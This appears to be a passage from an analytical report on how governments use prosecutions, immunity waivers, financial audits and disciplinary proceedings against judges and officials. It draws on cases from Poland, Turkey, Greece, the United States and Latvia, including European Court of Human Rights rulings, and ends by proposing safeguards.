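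On the same day Krystyna Pawłowicz, a member of parliament for the majority, told a news site that she hoped Tuleya would be the first judge to face proceedings in the Disciplinary Chamber, which did not exist yet. On 10 January 2018, just over three weeks after the hearing, the State Prosecutor's Office opened an investigation into whether Tuleya had disclosed secret information by allowing the recording. In April the Warsaw prosecutors dropped the budget vote case for a second time.

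The deputy disciplinary officers, Lasota and Radzik, opened five inquiries of their own into Tuleya during 2018. These concerned the recording, a television interview, two public meetings and a question he had sent to the EU Court of Justice about the new disciplinary system. None led to a disciplinary charge, and Tuleya said nobody had told him they were closed.

In February 2020, more than two years after the hearing, a prosecutor asked the Disciplinary Chamber for permission to charge Tuleya with abuse of power and with disclosing material from an investigation. He faced up to three years in prison. Jacek Wygoda, the member of the Chamber who made the first decision, refused on 9 June. He reasoned that the code of criminal procedure allowed a judge to open such a session and admit the media, so Tuleya could not have exceeded his powers by doing so. Wygoda also noted that the prosecutor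 in the courtroom had not objected.

### The reversal in November 2020

The prosecutor appealed, and on 18 November 2020 three other members of the Chamber reversed Wygoda's decision by two votes to one. They rejected the accusation of abuse of power and focused on the last few minutes of the hearing, when Tuleya read out long extracts from the witness statements.

Polish law makes it a crime to publish material from an investigation before it has come out in court proceedings. The majority held that "court proceedings" meant only those that follow an indictment, so a hearing about a dropped investigation did not count. On this view, Tuleya was entitled to open the session to the public, but he should have kept his spoken reasons general and left the details for the written version, which normally only the parties see.

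Ziobro defended the decision on the radio the next day, arguing that equality before the law means a judge who breaks the criminal code must answer for it like anyone else. The majority's reading of the phrase was arguable, but the majority also found that the disclosure had done no harm. The prosecutor in charge of the investigation had testified to this, and press releases from the State Prosecutor's Office confirmed it.

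The alleged crime was therefore that a judge had said too much when he gave reasons for a ruling. The American Bar Association's human rights centre noted that prosecutors had not alleged malice, the only exception to non-liability under the Council of Europe standard. A firm rule of non-liability would probably have stopped the case at the start. Tuleya had to rely on inviolability instead, so his protection depended on the Disciplinary Chamber.

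### Two years without work

The panel suspended Tuleya and cut his pay by 25 per cent, the smallest cut the law allowed. Piotr Schab, the chief disciplinary officer, was able to put the suspension into effect at once because Ziobro had made him president of the Warsaw Regional Court two days earlier. Radzik, who became the court's vice-president, later refused to let Tuleya teach law at a university or lecture to the Warsaw bar, saying this would compromise the dignity of judicial office.

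Tuleya did not recognise the Disciplinary Chamber's decision and ignored three summonses from the prosecutor in early 2021. On each date he joined demonstrators outside the prosecutors' building and told reporters that he would not go in. In March the prosecutor asked the Chamber for permission to arrest him.

Adam Roch, who would lift Juszczyszyn's suspension a year later, refused to authorise Tuleya's arrest on 22 April. He accepted that Tuleya would not come voluntarily, but an arrest also required a reasonable suspicion of a crime, and Roch did not find one. The prosecutor had never specified which secret facts Tuleya had revealed, and much of what happened in the Column Hall was already public because members had recorded it on their phones. Roch also thought that requiring a judge to leave evidence out of the reasons would defeat the purpose of a public session.

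Members of the same Chamber examined Tuleya's conduct three times within eleven months and found a reasonable suspicion only once. That finding kept him out of work because Roch could not reopen a final decision on immunity. Since prosecutors could appeal against refusals, they needed only one panel to agree with them.

The prosecutor appealed against Roch's decision too. So many members of the Chamber withdrew from the case that it never formed a panel, and the appeal was still pending when parliament abolished the Chamber in July 2022.

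Other courts sided with Tuleya, with as little effect as in Juszczyszyn's case. In February 2021 the Warsaw Court of Appeal held that he was still a judge with full immunity, because the Disciplinary Chamber was not a court. It accused prosecutors of only pretending to care about delays in one of his trials, when their own request had stopped all his cases. Schab announced that Tuleya remained suspended. In March 2022 another court issued a final order that he should be allowed to work, and Radzik replied by asking for a copy of a decision cancelling the suspension. A new president of the regional court reinstated him from 8 August. Schab, by then president of the appeal court above hers, cancelled her decision the same day.

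On 29 November 2022 the new Chamber of Professional Liability upheld Roch's refusal, found that Tuleya had acted within the law, and ended the suspension. He was reinstated the next day, a little over two years after the panel suspended him, and received his back pay.

The ruling did not restore Tuleya's immunity. The 2022 law required the new Chamber to review suspensions on its own initiative, but allowed it to review a decision lifting immunity only if the judge asked. The Chamber called this inconsistent. The criminal case therefore stayed open even though Supreme Court judges had found no crime. In April 2023 Tuleya told the news site Onet that he had gone to the State Prosecutor's Office as a witness in another matter, and that a prosecutor had approached him in the corridor, invited him to his office and asked to present the charges. Tuleya said he refused and left.

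### What the Strasbourg court held for Tuleya

In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to a fair trial in criminal cases already applies when a court decides whether to lift a judge's immunity, so the judge is entitled to an independent tribunal at that stage. Poland had not given Tuleya one, because the Disciplinary Chamber was neither independent nor lawfully established. The new Chamber had provided redress for his suspension, but he had received none for the loss of his immunity.

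The court also found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It concluded that the disciplinary inquiries and the criminal case, taken together, could be described as a strategy to intimidate or even silence him. It awarded him compensation for non-financial harm and rejected his claim for financial loss.

Considering the measures together mattered because each was easier to defend alone. The government had argued that the five inquiries only invited Tuleya to make voluntary statements and ended without charges. That is a fair answer to a complaint about any one inquiry, but it does not explain why the same two officers repeatedly wrote to him on new grounds.

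### Beata Morawiec and Józef Iwulski

Beata Morawiec, a Kraków judge who led a judges' association, had also publicly criticised the court reforms. Prosecutors accused her of corruption, which she denied. Such an accusation is very different from a complaint about how a judge runs a hearing, and immunity should not block it if the evidence is good. She was suspended and lost her immunity in October 2020, but an appeal panel of the Disciplinary Chamber reversed the decision in June 2021 and restored her immunity.

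Morawiec still took her case to Strasbourg, where the court ruled in her favour on 5 February 2026, more than five years after her suspension. Leblanc's *European Court of Human Rights condemns Poland for suspending a judge* reports that the court found violations of the right to a court, private life and freedom of expression. The court again used the phrase "a strategy aimed at intimidating the applicant" and added that the measures must have discouraged other judges from speaking about the reforms. Morawiec kept her immunity on appeal, but only after months in which the public knew her as a judge suspended over alleged corruption.

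Józef Iwulski headed the Supreme Court's labour chamber, which had refused to recognise the Disciplinary Chamber as a court. In July 2021 the Disciplinary Chamber lifted his immunity so that prosecutors could charge him over a 1982 judgment from his time as a military judge under martial law. The judgment had sent a man to prison for distributing leaflets.

Of the three Polish cases, this one came closest to the Chamber's complaint that Poland had never held judges to account for serving the communist state. People imprisoned under martial law had a real grievance, and a judge's later career on the Supreme Court does not remove it. But the judgment was almost forty years old, and Iwulski had been a Supreme Court judge for most of the time since. The authorities pursued him after his chamber had challenged the Disciplinary Chamber, which then decided whether he should lose his immunity. Even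 if the 1982 judgment was as bad as prosecutors claimed, it is hard to believe that he would have faced the same request if his chamber had ruled the other way.

### The Turkish exception for judges caught in the act

In Turkey, the body that had to consent to an investigation depended on the judge's court. Under the law quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Alparslan Altan v. Turkey* (2019), the full Constitutional Court decided whether to investigate one of its members, who could not take part in the discussion. If it agreed, it elected three other members to investigate with a prosecutor's powers, and they had to return to the full court before detaining anyone. For judges of the Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, and of the Supreme Administrative Court, a board of their own court normally decided. A separate law gave ordinary judges and prosecutors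 somewhat narrower protection.

All these laws made an exception for judges caught in the act of a serious crime, and the Polish constitution has one too. The exception is sensible, because the police should not have to wait for a committee before arresting a judge who has just shot somebody. Turkey's code of criminal procedure defines being caught in the act narrowly. The offence must be under way, or the suspect must have just committed it and been caught after a chase, or been caught with objects or evidence showing that it happened very recently.

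Turkish courts extended the exception by treating membership of an armed terrorist organisation, a serious crime under Turkish law, as a continuing offence. According to the Court of Cassation, a person commits this offence from the time they join until they leave, the organisation dissolves or the police arrest them. The courts therefore considered any judge arrested on suspicion of membership to have been caught in the act.

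Continuing offences are a common legal concept, and some of the judges who sued Turkey accepted that membership was one. They disputed only the inference that they had therefore been caught in the act. That inference made the immunity worthless against this accusation, because consent is required so that somebody independent tests the suspicion before an arrest, and under the Turkish reading the suspicion itself removed the need for the test. In *Tercan v. Turkey* (2021), which concerned another Constitutional Court judge, the European Court of Human Rights warned that the same reading could be used against anyone with immunity, including members of parliament.

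### The coup attempt and the government's account

The arrests followed an attempt to overthrow the government by force. On the night of 15 July 2016, soldiers bombarded the parliament building and the presidential compound, attacked the hotel where President Erdoğan was staying, fired at demonstrators and took the chief of the general staff hostage. More than 250 people died and over 2,500 were injured.

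The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in Pennsylvania, who denied any role. It called the movement the Fetullahist Terrorist Organisation / Parallel State Structure. "Parallel State Structure" refers to the claim that Gülen's followers had spent years placing members in the army, the civil service and the courts. The government said that judges who belonged to the network took instructions from its hierarchy on how to handle cases. If a judge did so, people in that judge's court were not getting an independent hearing.

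On 16 July the Ankara chief prosecutor sent the police a list of judges and prosecutors to take into custody. He wrote that the attempt to overthrow the constitutional order was still going on and that suspects might flee. The same day the HSK, the council that appoints and disciplines Turkish judges, suspended 2,735 judges and prosecutors. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Turan and Others v. Turkey* (2021), the HSK relied on investigation files it had received before the coup attempt and on information from the intelligence services.

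The older files help the government in one respect, because they suggest that officials did not invent the whole list overnight. But they also make it harder to argue that these people were caught in the act, because if the evidence was already on file, there had been time to ask for consent.

### How many judges lost their posts or their liberty

A decree of 23 July allowed the HSK to dismiss anyone it considered a member of a terrorist group or linked to one. On 24 August it dismissed 2,847 judges and prosecutors in a single decision, and another 1,393 lost their posts in the following months. The total of 4,240 comes from figures that the European Court of Human Rights took from the two sides in the case.

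Figures for arrests vary more. The Turkish government told the European Court of Human Rights that about 3,000 judges and prosecutors were taken into custody and then placed in pre-trial detention in the investigation that began on 16 July. They included two Constitutional Court judges and more than 160 members of the Court of Cassation and the Supreme Administrative Court. The authorities were looking for another 30 senior judges. Turkish Minute, an outlet run from exile, cited a Constitutional Court ruling of July 2017 that counted 4,664 people under investigation, 2,431 placed in pre-trial detention and 1,311 released to await trial. The outlet's totals for dismissals are inconsistent, so the figures in the European Court's judgments are safer to use. By any of these counts, the arrests were on a far larger scale than anything in Poland.

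The number of cases left little room to assess each person individually. The magistrates who ordered detention relied mainly on the HSK's suspension of the person and the Ankara prosecutor's request for an investigation. The HSK had itself started from the prosecutor's investigation when it decided to suspend, so each authority was in effect citing another, and for many people nobody had yet produced evidence of what they had done. Some cases did include evidence, such as a witness statement or signs that the judge had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging service that the authorities associated with the network.

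Magistrates then reviewed the detentions on paper, in large groups, and mostly repeated the original reasons. In *Baş v. Turkey* (2020), a European Court of Human Rights case, an ordinary judge had spent about a year and two months in detention without a court hearing.

### Alparslan Altan

Alparslan Altan had been a judge of the Constitutional Court since 2010 and its vice-president for four of those years. Police arrested him on 16 July 2016 and searched his home. Four days later he appeared before a magistrate with thirteen other suspects.

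Altan's lawyer asked the magistrate whether the detention request rested on the attempt to overthrow the constitutional order or only on membership of a terrorist organisation. The magistrate confirmed that it did not rest on the attempted overthrow. The lawyer replied that, in that case, nobody had caught Altan in the act of committing an offence, and that only the Constitutional Court could authorise an investigation. The magistrate ordered Altan's detention anyway, on the ground that membership was a continuing offence. The state of emergency began the next day.

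Altan's colleagues on the court dismissed him on 4 August, citing "information from the social environment" and an opinion that its members had formed over time. In January 2018 they unanimously rejected his complaint about his detention.

Most of the known evidence against Altan dates from after his arrest. Two anonymous witnesses and a former court employee, himself a suspect, said that Altan belonged to the network. One of the anonymous witnesses based this on Altan's social contacts. The former employee had noticed that Altan was always in the minority when the court decided complaints involving Gülen's followers. Altan had argued from the start that the accusations could only come from his dissenting opinions, and statements like the former employee's gave this argument some support.

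Prosecutors also had more substantial evidence, including ByLock messages in which suspected members discussed cases before the court, praised dissents by someone with the codename "Selahattin" and mentioned giving him a telephone line. The former employee identified Selahattin as Altan. That telephone and Altan's own had sent signals from the same location on 29 days. Altan was not accused of using ByLock. In March 2019 a criminal division of the Court of Cassation sentenced him to eleven years and three months in prison, with a right of appeal.

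The Strasbourg court gave its judgment the following month. According to the International Association of Judges' *HCtHR says Detention of Alparslan Altan* (2019), a majority found two violations of the right to liberty. Turkey had detained Altan unlawfully, and at the time of his initial detention there was no reasonable suspicion that he had committed an offence. The second finding concerns what the authorities knew in July 2016, so evidence they gathered later might justify a trial but could not show that they had good grounds when they detained him. The court did not order Turkey to pay his lost earnings because it was ruling on his detention, not his dismissal.

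### Turan and 426 others

In November 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on complaints from 427 judges and prosecutors in a single judgment. By then Turkish courts had convicted most of them of membership of a terrorist organisation and acquitted about sixteen, although many appeals were still pending.

The government pointed out that the Court of Cassation had treated membership as a continuing offence, and suspects as caught in the act, in earlier cases about other organisations. It followed the Turkish Constitutional Court in arguing that the main reason for applying the exception was the coup attempt, which the authorities were still fighting when the arrests began. It also argued that ordinary judges had no special protection against charges over "personal" offences, meaning those unconnected with their work, and that joining a terrorist organisation was one of these.

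The Strasbourg court accepted much of this account. It agreed that the coup attempt had created a public emergency threatening the life of the nation, and that it had to fully consider how soon afterwards the arrests came. It also accepted that national courts should normally interpret national law, and that protection for judges "does not mean impunity".

But the court unanimously held that the detentions were unlawful. Neither the government nor the Constitutional Court had claimed that police arrested these people during or immediately after an act directly linked to the coup. Alleged ties to the organisation behind it did not meet the definition of being caught in the act in Turkey's own code. The court added that legal certainty matters especially when a state detains a judge, because immunity exists to protect the courts' independence, not for the judge's personal benefit. It also found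 that the emergency had not strictly required Turkey to set the safeguards aside.

In a separate opinion, Judge Koskelo found a contradiction in the argument about personal offences. The government had said that members of the network inside the courts took orders about their cases, so it could not easily maintain that membership had nothing to do with their work as judges.

Many of the applicants had also complained that there was no reasonable suspicion against them. The court declined to examine this because thousands of similar cases were waiting and it had too few resources to consider them one by one. It therefore did not say how strong the evidence was for each of the 427 arrests. Judge Kūris objected to the official wording that there was "no need to examine" these complaints, which he thought certainly had merit. Koskelo wrote that the court had reached its practical limits.

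Each applicant received 5,000 euros for harm and legal costs combined, a total of about 2.1 million euros. The court said it took account of the number of similar cases when setting the individual award. Juszczyszyn, who never went to prison, received 30,000 euros. A government may therefore pay less per judge when it detains thousands than when it suspends one.

Turkey's highest courts kept their position after the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ruled against Turkey. In July 2019 the Court of Cassation responded to the Altan judgment by insisting that its own reading was neither unreasonable nor arbitrary, and in June 2020 the Constitutional Court held that the Strasbourg court should not interpret Turkish law in place of Turkish courts. Saadet Yüksel, the Turkish judge on the Strasbourg panel, also disagreed with her colleagues' reasoning about ordinary judges, but she voted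 with them because an earlier judgment had settled the point.

### Disciplinary figures for 2026

The HSK continues to discipline and dismiss judges and prosecutors, on a much smaller scale than in 2016. Hürriyet Daily News reported an announcement by the justice minister, Akın Gürlek, that the council had so far in 2026 decided the cases of 525 judges and prosecutors and punished 333 of them.

| Outcome | Judges and prosecutors |
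|---|---|
| Warning | 168 |
| Dismissal | 84 |
| Reassignment | 30 |
| Reprimand | 24 |
| Pay cut | 23 |
| Halt in promotion | 4 |
| No punishment | 192 |

Gürlek presented the figures as part of a fight against crime syndicates inside and outside the courts. Some of the 84 may well have taken bribes from criminals, and if so, dismissing them was right. But he gave no breakdown of the charges, so the figures don't show whether the council removed only corrupt judges or also a few inconvenient ones.

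A high total could reflect widespread corruption or a thorough inspectorate, and political pressure is possible even when the total is low. Poland's Disciplinary Chamber, for example, suspended only a handful of judges over their rulings. The fact that 37 per cent escaped punishment here does not prove that the council was fair. Tuleya's five disciplinary inquiries would have counted as cases without punishment, but the European Court of Human Rights still treated them as part of a campaign against him.

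The signs that help distinguish pressure from accountability depend on the details of each case, most of which would be in the council's files. The minister who announced the totals also chairs the council.

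## Tax audits and financial investigations of officials

Poland's anti-corruption bureau needed only its head's signature to start checking whether a judge had declared everything he owned. A prosecutor needed a court's consent to charge a judge with a crime, but starting a check did not involve a charge.

### Why these inquiries are easy to open

Polish judges had to file financial declarations, which the courts published online each year. A declaration covered cash, real estate, shares and any single item worth more than 10,000 zlotys (roughly 2,300 euros), including anything owned jointly with a spouse. Few people could fill in such forms for years without forgetting a savings account or misjudging the value of a car. An inspector who reads a file closely will probably find a mistake, so it matters a lot who chooses which files to inspect.

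The law gave the bureau's officers the general task of verifying that officials' declarations were accurate, so they could check a declaration without suspecting bribery. Their checks could also extend to people who held no office. Joint property could lead them to a spouse's bank accounts, tax returns to an accountant, and the sale of a vehicle to its buyer.

The low threshold is justified because declarations would be pointless if nobody could check them without prior evidence of a crime. A judge who owns three flats on a judge's salary, for example, should have to explain them. The Polish government told the European Court of Human Rights that it published judges' declarations on the recommendation of GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group. A government can therefore harass an individual judge through a procedure that anti-corruption campaigners asked for.

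### The audit of Waldemar Żurek

Waldemar Żurek, the Kraków judge who later became justice minister, had been spokesman for the National Council of the Judiciary since March 2014. He told the Strasbourg court that no authority had taken such measures against him before Law and Justice won the 2015 election. The court's 2022 judgment contains a detailed chronology of what followed.

In November 2016 the bureau asked the Kraków appeal court for Żurek's declarations for 2010 to 2015. He heard about this from the court's president and wrote to ask whether the check was routine or part of a case against him. Early in 2017 an official at the bureau called the work "routine activities" in a letter to another court president. Żurek wrote again in February to ask who had ordered the checks and when they would end, but he still had no answer in August.

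On 13 April 2017 the bureau authorised a formal audit of Żurek's declarations for 2012 to 2017. It was supposed to take three months but seems to have run until January 2018. The tax authorities began their own audit at the same time. Prosecutors questioned his parents, who were in their seventies, and the bureau extended its checks to his wife, who was pregnant. The government replied that the bureau had done nothing to his family except obtain access to their bank data, which it needed because he and his wife owned property jointly.

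In December 2017 the couple learned that the Warsaw Regional Court had allowed the bureau to collect data about them from nearly 300 banks and financial institutions. According to Żurek, officers also visited his accountant at her office and questioned her informally, without keeping a record. They questioned a man who had bought a tractor from him many years earlier, and they looked into a land purchase made 22 years earlier.

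These steps are hard to connect to any particular suspicion, because neither the bureau nor the government ever told the court what the suspicion was. Some of them would look ordinary in another case, since an auditor checking a sale may well need to ask the buyer about it.

### The bureau's explanations

The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau said in a three-sentence notice, *Control of asset declarations of judge Waldemar Żurek*, that its earlier analysis of the declarations had given grounds for the audit, but it did not describe those grounds. The government later added that the bureau had examined judges' declarations in two stages and picked six of the country's roughly 10,000 judges because their declarations contained irregularities. The government gave the court no details about the other five, so nobody could compare their declarations with Żurek's.

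On 19 April 2017 the bureau's officers walked into a meeting at the National Council of the Judiciary to hand Żurek the audit authorisation. The bureau defended this in *The CBA has begun a control of asset declarations* (2017), saying that officers had to present their identity cards and the authorisation in person and that the law did not allow them to open an audit by post. It said they had arranged to meet Żurek on 13 April, a date he had chosen, but he cancelled and they could not reach him afterwards. The government added that the officers went in because he refused to leave the meeting room.

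The regulation that the bureau quoted requires an officer to show the authorisation before starting work, so the bureau did not simply invent the visit to embarrass Żurek. But the regulation does not explain why the officers hurried. On 18 April his lawyer had written that the judge would appear if summoned but was not free until 27 April, and the officers came the next day. The European Court of Human Rights doubted the visit's legality because the government had not cited a specific provision requiring officers to deliver the decision.

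The parties also disagreed about what the audit had found. The government said that the bureau had sent prosecutors a report on irregularities. The government did not tell the court what these irregularities were, and the prosecutors apparently did nothing about them. The court quoted Amnesty International, which reported that the bureau had found no major breach, only inconsistent reporting of daily allowances. The court concluded that seventeen months of checks appeared to have produced no concrete results.

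The judgment does not, however, settle whether Żurek owed tax on the tractor sale. In November 2018 a deputy disciplinary officer charged him with failing to file a return and pay tax on the sale. The court noted that these charges seemed to come from the audit, but it did not rule on them because the disciplinary case was still pending. Even if he owed the tax, that would be a small finding for an inquiry that involved nearly 300 financial institutions.

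### The inspection and the published declaration

On 28 April 2017 the justice ministry received an anonymous letter about Żurek. The writer supported the minister's reforms, complained that Żurek spent more time on television than reading files, and passed on a rumour that assistants wrote his judgments. The next day the ministry asked the Kraków appeal court how many hearings Żurek had held since 2015, how many cases he had finished and how many assistants he had.

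The appeal court's president replied that there had been no complaints about delays in Żurek's cases and no irregularities in his work. He also doubted that the letter justified an inquiry. The ministry asked again for a statistical comparison with other judges, and the president answered that no other judge there had a comparable workload. The court found it "striking" that such a letter had led to an inspection.

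A year later Żurek asked the new president of the appeal court to keep his financial declaration off the internet, because he and his family had received threats. The president agreed on 24 May 2018. On 16 June the minister reversed that decision without giving reasons, and Żurek had no way to challenge it.

The government argued that publication could not be a sanction against one man, since every judge's declaration was public. This argument had some merit, and the published version would have omitted his home address. But the law made an exception for judges in danger, and the minister overrode a decision to apply it and did not explain why the danger was not real.

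### How the court decided under Article 10

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression. Żurek argued that the authorities had punished him for his statements about the court reforms. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, an applicant first has to produce enough evidence to make the link between the speech and the measures plausible. The government then has to prove that it acted for other reasons.

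The court found such a link partly because each measure followed critical statements by Żurek. The timing was weak evidence, since he spoke out regularly for more than two years. But the people who took these measures had either been appointed by the minister or belonged to bodies that the executive controlled, and no specific, substantiated irregularity seemed to have prompted the audit or the inspection.

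The government did not show how the bureau chose the six judges or what was wrong with Żurek's declarations, either of which could have made its claim of neutral treatment plausible. The court said it could see no plausible motive other than a wish to intimidate him over his views. All seven judges found a violation of Article 10 and said the measures must have discouraged other judges from speaking. The court awarded Żurek 15,000 euros for distress and 10,000 for costs.

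### Judge Wojtyczek's separate opinion

Krzysztof Wojtyczek, who later dissented in Juszczyszyn's case, voted with the other judges on Article 10. He dissented on a different complaint, that Żurek could not ask a court to review the early end of his term on the National Council. But Wojtyczek (2022), in *Partly Dissenting, Partly Concurring Opinion of Judge Wojtyczek*, also criticised his colleagues' reasoning about speech.

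He thought the court should have separated Żurek's official statements from his own opinions, because a spokesman who presents his institution's position is not exercising a personal freedom. He accepted that enough of the statements were personal for Article 10 to apply. He would have left out Żurek's dismissal as spokesman of the Kraków court, since a court president may replace a spokesman at any time, and considered only the audit, the inspection and the publication of the declaration. He also objected to giving judges stronger protection than other citizens, and to protecting their statements in defence of judicial independence more than their other statements.

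Wojtyczek thought the judgment was weakened by the majority's reliance on a presumption that the government had failed to rebut. He suggested that the court could have partly avoided this problem by also examining the audit and the publication under Article 8, which protects private life. Going through somebody's bank accounts interferes with private life whatever the motive, so the government would have to justify the search itself, and the official would not first have to link it to something he had said.

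### Andreas Georgiou

Unlike the inspectors in Kraków, who examined a judge's personal finances, Greek prosecutors pursued a statistician, Andreas Georgiou, over the government's accounts. Georgiou, a former International Monetary Fund economist, took over the Greek statistical office in 2010, during the debt crisis. His office revised the 2009 budget deficit upwards to more than 15 per cent of national income, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the figures.

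Greek prosecutors charged him with inflating the deficit at the country's expense. His accusers believed the higher figure had helped foreign lenders impose harsher austerity. Greek courts eventually dropped that accusation, but in 2017 an appeal court convicted him of a breach of duty because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without putting them to a vote of his office's board. The court gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

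Georgiou argued that European rules made the head of a statistical office responsible for its figures so that a board could not vote on them. The Greek supreme court upheld his conviction without explaining why it would not refer that question to the EU Court of Justice. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that this failure to explain had denied him a fair trial.

His case resembles Tuleya's more than Żurek's, since the charge concerned how he did his job. It also shows that a minor procedural fault can be used against an official once an investigation has begun. After first alleging a fraud against the nation, prosecutors were left with a case about a vote that had not been held.

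### Jerome Powell and the renovation

The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates, and a president can legally dismiss members of its seven-person board only "for cause". President Donald Trump wanted lower rates. In June 2025 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, testified briefly to a Senate committee about the renovation of its headquarters. A month later Bill Pulte, head of the federal housing finance agency, called that testimony deceptive. He offered no evidence, according to CBS News' *Fed watchdog finds no laws broken in $2.5 billion Fed renovations*. Powell asked the Fed's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, to examine the project.

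In January 2026 Powell announced in a video that federal prosecutors had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas (orders to hand over evidence) and had threatened an indictment over his testimony. CBS News' *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell* reports what followed. In March Judge James Boasberg cancelled the subpoenas, finding that they were a pretext to make Powell vote for lower rates or resign, and in April he refused to reconsider. Two prosecutors and an investigator then turned up unannounced at the Fed's building site, where staff refused to let them in.

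On 24 April Jeanine Pirro, the chief federal prosecutor in Washington, closed the investigation, two days after telling reporters that it was continuing. She did so partly because Boasberg's ruling had left her few ways to pursue it, and partly because Thom Tillis, a senator from Trump's own party, had refused to vote for any successor to Powell until she dropped the case. Relying on this kind of pressure as a safeguard would be risky. Tillis had leverage because Powell's term as chair was about to end and the president needed the Senate to confirm a replacement.

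Horowitz published his report on 30 September. As Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement*, he found that the Fed had started the renovation without a full cost estimate and had never fixed a maximum price. A maximum price could have made the builder absorb some of the inflation. The renovation therefore deserved scrutiny, but after a review that included Powell's testimony, Horowitz found no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone had committed a federal crime.

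Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 2 October that the department was not reopening the criminal case (Brown, 2026, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*), but he did not rule out looking further into how the Fed had overseen the project (Political Wire, 2026, *Justice Dept Won’t Reopen Criminal Probe Into Fed’s Powell*). Powell stopped being chair in May, but the subpoenas gave him a reason to stay on the board, where his term runs until January 2028. He had said that he would stay at least until he was convinced the investigation was over.

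### Lisa Cook's mortgages

In August 2025 Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, another member of the Fed's board, for alleged mortgage fraud. No president had ever tried to dismiss a Fed governor. The accusation was that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had applied for loans on a home in Michigan and a flat in Georgia and called each her principal residence. Borrowers usually get better terms on the home they live in.

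Cook denies fraud, and no prosecutor has charged her. According to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026), the administration has referred the case to the Justice Department, and Cook's lawyers say she described the Georgia flat as a vacation home during the application. According to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026), they also pointed to reports that four members of Trump's cabinet, and Blanche, had filed similar applications without anyone suggesting wrongdoing. If those reports are right, officials chose to examine her applications for some reason other than their contents, though that would not prove the applications were accurate.

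Cook sued, and a federal judge ordered that she keep her job during the case. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that order in place. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Trump had not given her the legally required chance to answer the charges. Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026) quotes his remark that "it at least remains an open question what precisely happened here". The court did not decide whether the alleged conduct would justify dismissing her.

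Cook's protection comes from the Fed's unusual position. On the day it ruled in her case, the Supreme Court also upheld Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission and struck down the legal protection against dismissal for that agency's members, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's attempt to fire Fed's Lisa Cook*. An FTC member facing the same mortgage allegations would have had no such protection while a court examined them.

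The Supreme Court had said that Trump could try again to fire Cook if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond. In October he set up a "committee of inquiry" to hold a closed hearing and recommend whether there was cause to remove her. Its members are Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser, Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead an employment agency, and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labour secretary. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that Trump argued in the notice that a president has a duty to fire subordinates who cannot be trusted to tell the truth. That would be a fair reason to dismiss a governor who had committed fraud, but Trump made the accusation and also chose all three people who will assess it.

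On 6 November both sides asked the federal judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). Cook's lawyers at first welcomed the chance to present her case. In a letter released on 17 November, they declined to attend, calling the panel "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration had already warned that the committee might draw adverse conclusions from her absence. The hearing is set for 14 December, and Cook remains on the board for now.

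### Ilmārs Rimšēvičs

In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of bribery and then barred him from his duties while it investigated. He denied taking bribes. Because Latvia uses the euro, he also sat on the European Central Bank's governing council, which sets interest rates for the euro area.

Under EU law a state may remove a central bank governor only for serious misconduct or if he no longer meets the conditions for the job, and the governor can challenge the removal at the EU Court of Justice. Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, and the European Central Bank both challenged his suspension, and the court annulled it in February 2019. The court treated the suspension as a removal from office, since a government could otherwise get rid of a governor by suspending him repeatedly. It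 held that Latvia had not given it enough evidence of serious misconduct.

The court did not stop the criminal investigation or rule that he was innocent. He returned to work, and a Latvian court later convicted him of bribery. The annulment did not prove a political plot. The early suspension and the limited evidence given to the court looked like signs of pressure, but neither showed whether he had taken the money.

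### Protection that would still allow the Latvian case

Immunity from financial inquiries would have spared Żurek but also protected Rimšēvičs. A rule that investigators may examine an official's finances only when they can already prove a crime would have had the same effect, because bribery usually has to be proved from those finances.

Requiring a judge's approval for bank searches is more promising, but it did not help Żurek, because a regional court approved the request to nearly 300 institutions. Approval does little to protect officials if the judge only checks that the form is complete. In Powell's case, Judge Boasberg asked the crucial question of why the prosecutors wanted the evidence.

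A better rule would separate routine checks from targeted ones. An audit agency could choose officials for routine checks at random, so that a minister or agency head could not single out a critic. For a targeted inquiry, it would have to show an independent judge a specific written suspicion and get the judge's permission again to continue after a few months. Under this rule, the Polish bureau would have had to say in 2016 what was wrong with Żurek's declarations. If the problem was an inconsistent daily allowance, a judge could have sent the matter to the tax office and kept the officers out of his accountant's office. The Latvian investigators could have stated a specific suspicion, bribery. They might have needed some secrecy at first, but they could have given the judge a sealed file.

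These rules would not have stopped the inquiry into Cook. The allegation against her is specific and concerns two documents that anyone can compare. Even if officials searched her records because of her position on interest rates, they found something that a judge would probably let them investigate. She is protected because she keeps her job until an independent court has seen the evidence. The EU Court applied much the same principle to Rimšēvičs, so a governor who had taken bribes went back to running a central bank while prosecutors prepared his trial. Latvia could have avoided that by giving the court stronger evidence when asked.

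## Smear campaigns in Poland, Hungary and Turkey

The audit of Waldemar Żurek apparently led to no criminal charge, but it gave officials material for journalists. In July 2019 a media adviser to the Polish justice ministry suggested that stories about Żurek focus on his allowances and the tax he allegedly owed for his old tractor. Officials don't need a court's consent to plant a story, and they never have to prove it before a tribunal.

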